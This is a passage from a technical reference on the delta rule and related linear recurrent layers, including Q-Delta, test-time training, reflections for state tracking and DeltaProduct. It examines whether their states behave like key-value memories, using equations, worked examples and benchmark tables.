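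$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t - \lambda_t S_{t-1}q_t\big)\,k_t^\top ,$$

where each head computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Gupta and colleagues' query-derived erasure is similar but uses only the part of the query at right angles to the key.

The added term changes what the memory stores. If one key-value pair repeats and its query equals its key $k$, the writes stop once the state returns $v/(1+\lambda)$ at $k$, which is two thirds of $v$ for $\lambda = 0.5$. The rule therefore no longer drives the state to return $v$ at $k$, and *Q-Delta* acknowledges that the rule is not a strict gradient step on a squared error.

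The case for the extra term rests partly on a measurement in a trained 340-million-parameter Q-Delta model. Over 10,000 tokens in three layers, the cosine between the old state's read at the key and its read at the query averaged about 0.07. The two reads are thus almost unrelated, but this is not necessarily a fault. A token may have to store one thing and look up another, and a good memory would then return different values for the key and the query. Recall requires a query to match the key of an earlier token, which this measurement does not test. The model was also trained with the new rule, so a plain delta-rule model could give a different figure.

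The table compares Q-Delta with Gated DeltaNet after training on the same data. All entries are percentages.

| Test | Model size | Gated DeltaNet | Q-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general benchmarks, average | 340M | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| Eight general benchmarks, average | 1.3B | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Number in filler text, 4,000 tokens | 1.3B | 76.6 | 94.2 |
| Unpredictable value, 4,000 tokens | 1.3B | 21.4 | 48.0 |
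| Six recall tasks on real text, average | 340M | 34.2 | 34.4 |

Q-Delta's large gains are on needle tests. On real text, it did better on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three. The ablation varies the strength of the query term but not its direction, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the query. Gupta and colleagues' test with a random direction raised the same doubt.

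If we ignore the forget gate, each write multiplies the combined error by $1-\beta_t\,k_t\cdot(k_t+\lambda_t q_t)$. In the same work, the quantity subtracted from 1 averaged 0.043 over the training of the 340-million-parameter model, so an average write removes about 4% of the error. This layer mostly makes small adjustments, although a few tokens may still produce large ones.

### A challenge from test-time training

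In test-time training, the state of a layer is the weights of a small network. For each token, the layer updates those weights with a gradient step that trains the network to map the token's key to its value, then applies the network to the query. DeltaNet is the case where the network is a single matrix and the loss is the squared error. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that such layers do not behave like memories of keys and values.

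The experiments used two designs, LaCT and ViTTT, whose memories are nonlinear networks. Some LaCT models predicted text and others generated views of a scene from new camera positions, while ViTTT classified images. Both designs update the network to increase the dot product between its output and the value, whereas DeltaNet updates its memory to reduce the squared distance between them.

One test increased the number of gradient steps per update in trained models. The networks then fitted their keys and values better, but text prediction and view synthesis both got worse. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch with the sign of every update reversed, so that the network moved away from the values it was supposed to store. They also replaced every query with the same token's key. The table gives these results and those of a version reduced to plain additive linear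 attention. PSNR measures image accuracy in decibels, and higher is better.

| Version | Text, perplexity | New views, PSNR | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Reversed updates | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Additive linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Finally, they plotted the keys and queries of a LaCT model in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to place similar vectors close together. The keys and queries formed separate groups, so a nonlinear network trained on the keys would receive unfamiliar inputs when the layer applied it to queries.

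None of these experiments used DeltaNet, and their implications for a linear state differ from case to case.

Under the delta rule, taking $m$ gradient steps on the same pair at strength $\beta$ is equivalent to one write at strength $1-(1-\beta)^m$, so ten steps at 0.1 equal a single write at about 0.65. On the memory account, the extra steps can do harm, because a stronger write disturbs the values at overlapping keys more. Schnurr and colleagues' DeltaNet did better on long tables when they weakened its late writes. How closely a memory fits the newest pair is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the model.

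Reversing the updates of an additive memory changes almost nothing. The state becomes $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, and a sign change in the trained value weights restores the original. A head that files $-v$ under $k$ can look things up just as well. With the delta rule's squared error, though, the reversed update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} R_t - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top , \qquad R_t = I + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top ,$$

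and $R_t$ enlarges old content at the key with every write. Ten writes to one key at $\beta = 0.5$ would multiply that content by about 58, and no change of sign in the values prevents it. The result therefore should not carry over to DeltaNet.

A linear state can retrieve stored values even when the keys and queries form separate groups. If the keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the queries $(1,0,5)$ and $(0,1,5)$ lie far from both, yet each returns exactly one stored value. Retrieval depends only on the dot products between queries and keys, and the third entry of each query adds nothing to them because the keys are zero there.

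Using keys as queries should substantially impair a delta-rule layer. At full strength the state returns $v_t$ at $k_t$, so the output would be the current token's own value and nothing from the past. An additive memory would still return values filed under similar keys, but it would lose a common kind of lookup. In the earlier example of a chemist called Ilse Varga, a single layer files "Varga" under a key made from the preceding word, "Ilse". When "Ilse" occurs again, retrieving "Varga" requires a query made from "Ilse" itself, but the key at that position is made from the word before it. This loss could have little effect on perplexity, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on such a lookup. The comparisons in the table above include no direct test of recall.

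The reduction to linear attention is the most informative result for the models in this reference. Updating only the last layer of the small network gave the best perplexity, 15.93, and removing the remaining components to leave linear attention raised it to 16.80. A more elaborate memory thus brought little benefit. Additive linear attention is itself an associative memory in form, although Liu and colleagues describe linear attention as a learned mixing of features and present it as an alternative to the memory account. Their tests do not establish whether a trained model uses it for lookup.

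### Moving content instead of erasing it

A state can also follow a changing situation, such as the position of a ball under one of several cups, which is called state tracking. The delta rule can do this if the write strength $\beta$ can exceed 1. When the key $k$ has unit length, erasure multiplies the part of a stored key along $k$ by $1-\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ that part changes sign and keeps its length, so the matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$ is a reflection.

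Take $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, $\beta = 2$ and a value of zero, and apply the rule to the original small memory:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two columns have swapped places. The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(-1,3)$ and $(0,1)$ returns $(2,1)$, although no token wrote those pairs. A second reflection can extend the swap to a cycle of three columns. In general, two reflections produce a rotation by twice the angle between their keys.

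As a way of storing a value, $\beta = 2$ is useless. The new error at the key is

$$v_t - S_t k_t = -(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t),$$

so the write overshoots and leaves an error of the same length. If a head reflected at every token while also writing new random values, its interference would grow without limit. A head should therefore reflect mainly at tokens where it has little to store.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, show why ordinary layers cannot solve some state-tracking tasks. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. On a long run of 1s, the answer alternates at every token. A matrix multiplies certain vectors by a single number, called an eigenvalue. If the matrix applied to the state at each token has only real, non-negative eigenvalues, the state eventually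 settles or grows steadily during such a run, and at finite precision the model can no longer tell odd from even. An eigenvalue of $-1$ solves the problem by flipping the sign of the state at each 1.

The remedy is to double DeltaNet's write strength, so that it ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and to stretch Mamba's decay factors to range from $-1$ to 1. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy.

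| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | The same, with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, factors from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, factors from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Negative factors multiplying the state are enough to track parity, but counting modulo 3 or 5 also requires a rotation. DeltaNet can produce a rotation through successive reflections, but Mamba can't because its factors act on each channel separately.

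The effect on language models was much smaller. In a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet trained on 100 billion tokens, the wider range barely changed the average score on general benchmarks, which went from 46.1% to 45.8%. Two recall scores rose, from 35.2% to 37.2% and from 28.7% to 33.1%, and another fell from 11.8% to 6.6%. Perplexity improved on code and mathematics, where tracking a state should help. That improvement is indirect evidence and does not establish whether any head had learned to reflect.

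### Permutations and the shell game

In a harder task, the model reads a list of rearrangements of a few items and must give the current arrangement after each one. Unlike in parity, the order of the steps matters. A single DeltaNet layer can swap only two items per token. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) lets each token make several delta-rule updates in a row, each with its own key, value and write strength. With $m$ updates, one token can rearrange $m+1$ items.

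They trained models on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. For three items, a single layer needed two updates per token, and for five items it needed four, as the theory predicts. Four items needed only two updates, one fewer than expected. Two are enough because the 24 arrangements of four items correspond to rotations in three dimensions, and a pair of reflections can produce any such rotation. When $\beta$ could not exceed 1, the models failed even at the training length, however many updates they made.

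Siems and colleagues then examined a model that had learned the four-item task. In one head, both write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 arrangements, and three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys. The head had evidently learned the rotations. This is direct evidence that a trained state can do something other than store and retrieve pairs, though the model was trained only on this task.

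More layers can in theory replace more updates per token. According to the later conference version by Siems and colleagues, a four-layer DeltaNet can track any number of items, but one of its layers needs a lookup table, which for five items would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ entries. In the experiments, DeltaNets with up to five layers did not learn the harder permutation tasks.

Mamba-3 is a recent version of Mamba whose state updates already rotate fixed pairs of channels. Fujii and Yamakita (2026) added a reflection to these updates in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*. They trained models on sequences of up to 64 swaps of neighbouring items in an arrangement of five. The table shows how often the models predicted the final arrangement correctly, averaged over three runs.

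| Model | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Mamba-3 with reflection, one block | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| DeltaProduct, four updates per token | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Mamba-3 with the reflection became less accurate on longer sequences. This may be because its write strength approaches 2 without reaching it. At $\beta = 1.99$, each reflection flips part of the content and shrinks that part by 1%, and these losses accumulate.

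Fujii and Yamakita also trained models on a shell game. The model is shown a ball under one of five identical cups, then up to 16 swaps, and has to reach for the cup with the ball. It receives only the cups' positions, sorted from one side to the other, so nothing identifies an individual cup. When the timing of the swaps varied, Mamba-3 with the reflection tracked the ball through longer sequences more reliably than DeltaProduct and Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet did best on the symbolic swaps, so which reflecting design works best depends on the task.

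### Is a rearranged state still a table?

One can still describe the state in the shell game as a table with positions as keys and their contents as values. A reflection changes the position under which the ball is stored. Someone who knew the keys could find the ball by reading the state after any number of swaps.

However, the table no longer records what the tokens wrote. A swap token can have a value of zero and still change which value every later query returns. Its information enters only through the key, which determines how the old content moves. The number of swaps also has little to do with the memory's capacity. After 64 swaps of five items, the state still needs to distinguish only 120 arrangements, which takes about seven bits.

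A head that computes parity works even less like a lookup table. It stores one value at one key and flips the value's sign at each 1 in the input, so the final sign gives the answer. The state matrix has no entry for any particular token. Calling this a key-value association is correct but doesn't explain how the head computes parity.

### What the convolution contributes

Many recurrent layers pass their keys, values and queries through a short convolution, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and those of the few tokens before it. This step can matter as much for recall as the state does. Without it, a single additive layer cannot recall which letters were paired in a text, however large its state is. Each token writes its own value at its own key, so a text that pairs A with B and C with D produces the same sum of four writes as one that pairs A with D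 and C with B.

A convolution lets token B write its own value at a key made from the earlier token A. The convolution forms the association, and the state only stores it. An earlier layer can also form the association, and a forget gate or the delta rule can do so to some extent, because they make the state depend on token order. It is less clear how much of a trained language model's recall comes from its convolutions.

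The convolution is also a small memory. If the useful context is only two or three tokens back, the layer can pass it on without reading from the state. Researchers who attribute a head's whole output to its state matrix miss this route. The original Mamba also bypasses the state by adding a multiple of the layer's current input directly to the read, so the layer has an output even when its state is empty.

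### Normalised reads and output gates

Most of these layers rescale each read to a standard length before using it, which discards the strength of the read. Suppose a state holds only the value $(2,1)$ at the key $(1,0)$. The query $(1,0)$ returns $(2,1)$, and the query $(0.01,1)$, which hardly matches the key, returns $(0.02,0.01)$. Rescaling turns both into about $(1.26,0.63)$, so later layers cannot use the head's output to distinguish a strong match from an amplified faint one.

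Normalisation also changes the effect of forgetting. If a head has one forget gate for the whole state and writes nothing new, every read shrinks by the same factor and normalisation restores its length, so the head's output stays the same until the numbers become extremely small. This decay therefore fades old content only relative to newer writes. The half-lives in the section on forget gates describe the state, not the output.

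An output gate multiplies each channel of the normalised read by a number computed from the current token. When every gate in a head is near zero, the head's state has almost no effect on the prediction at that token. The gate can also contribute information that the memory does not contain. If a head always reads $(1,1)$, gates of $(0.9,0.1)$ for one token and $(0.2,0.8)$ for another still produce different outputs. Deleting such a head could therefore damage predictions even if its memory was never used for lookup.

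### The account as algebra

A defender of the memory account can reply that all of these operations are still reads and writes. *Q-Delta* contains a general version of the argument. Let any matrix $P_t$ act on the old state before each write:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}P_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

Unrolled, this becomes

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta_i\, v_i\, \tilde k_{t,i}^\top, \qquad \tilde k_{t,i} = P_t^\top P_{t-1}^\top \cdots P_{i+1}^\top\, k_i .$$

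As in the unrolled form of Gated DeltaNet, later tokens change only the keys. The formula covers decay, erasure, reflections, rotations and Q-Delta's own rule. A convolution is a fixed mixture of neighbouring vectors, and an output gate multiplies the result of the read. Liu and colleagues extend the form to nonlinear memories whose last layer is linear and has no bias. In their version, the "keys", "values" and "queries" are complicated functions of the text, and part of the transformation applied to the query changes with every token.

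The reply is correct, but the form it relies on fits every choice of $P_t$ and so rules out very little. It no longer implies that an item can be retrieved with the key that stored it. In the random-key model with $d_k = 128$ and writes at $\beta = 2$, the amount retrieved with the original key halves after about 44 tokens. Applying the same reflections to the query still recovers the content completely, so an auditor who tested the state with recorded keys would wrongly conclude that the head had lost it.

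Several other predictions hold only under conditions that the algebra does not guarantee. The number of stored pairs limits recall only in tasks that, unlike tracking a ball, require a separate entry for each pair. A smaller error at the keys improves the output only if later queries resemble those keys and the rest of the network uses the values they retrieve. The limits from size and linearity still hold, so a state with $d_k$ columns cannot exactly return independent values for more than $d_k$ keys, and any information a model retains about a long text must fit into its states and convolutions.

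Standard DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so a single write can shrink or erase stored content but cannot flip its sign. The predictions about overwriting and fading apply much more directly to these layers than to models with the wider range of $\beta$.
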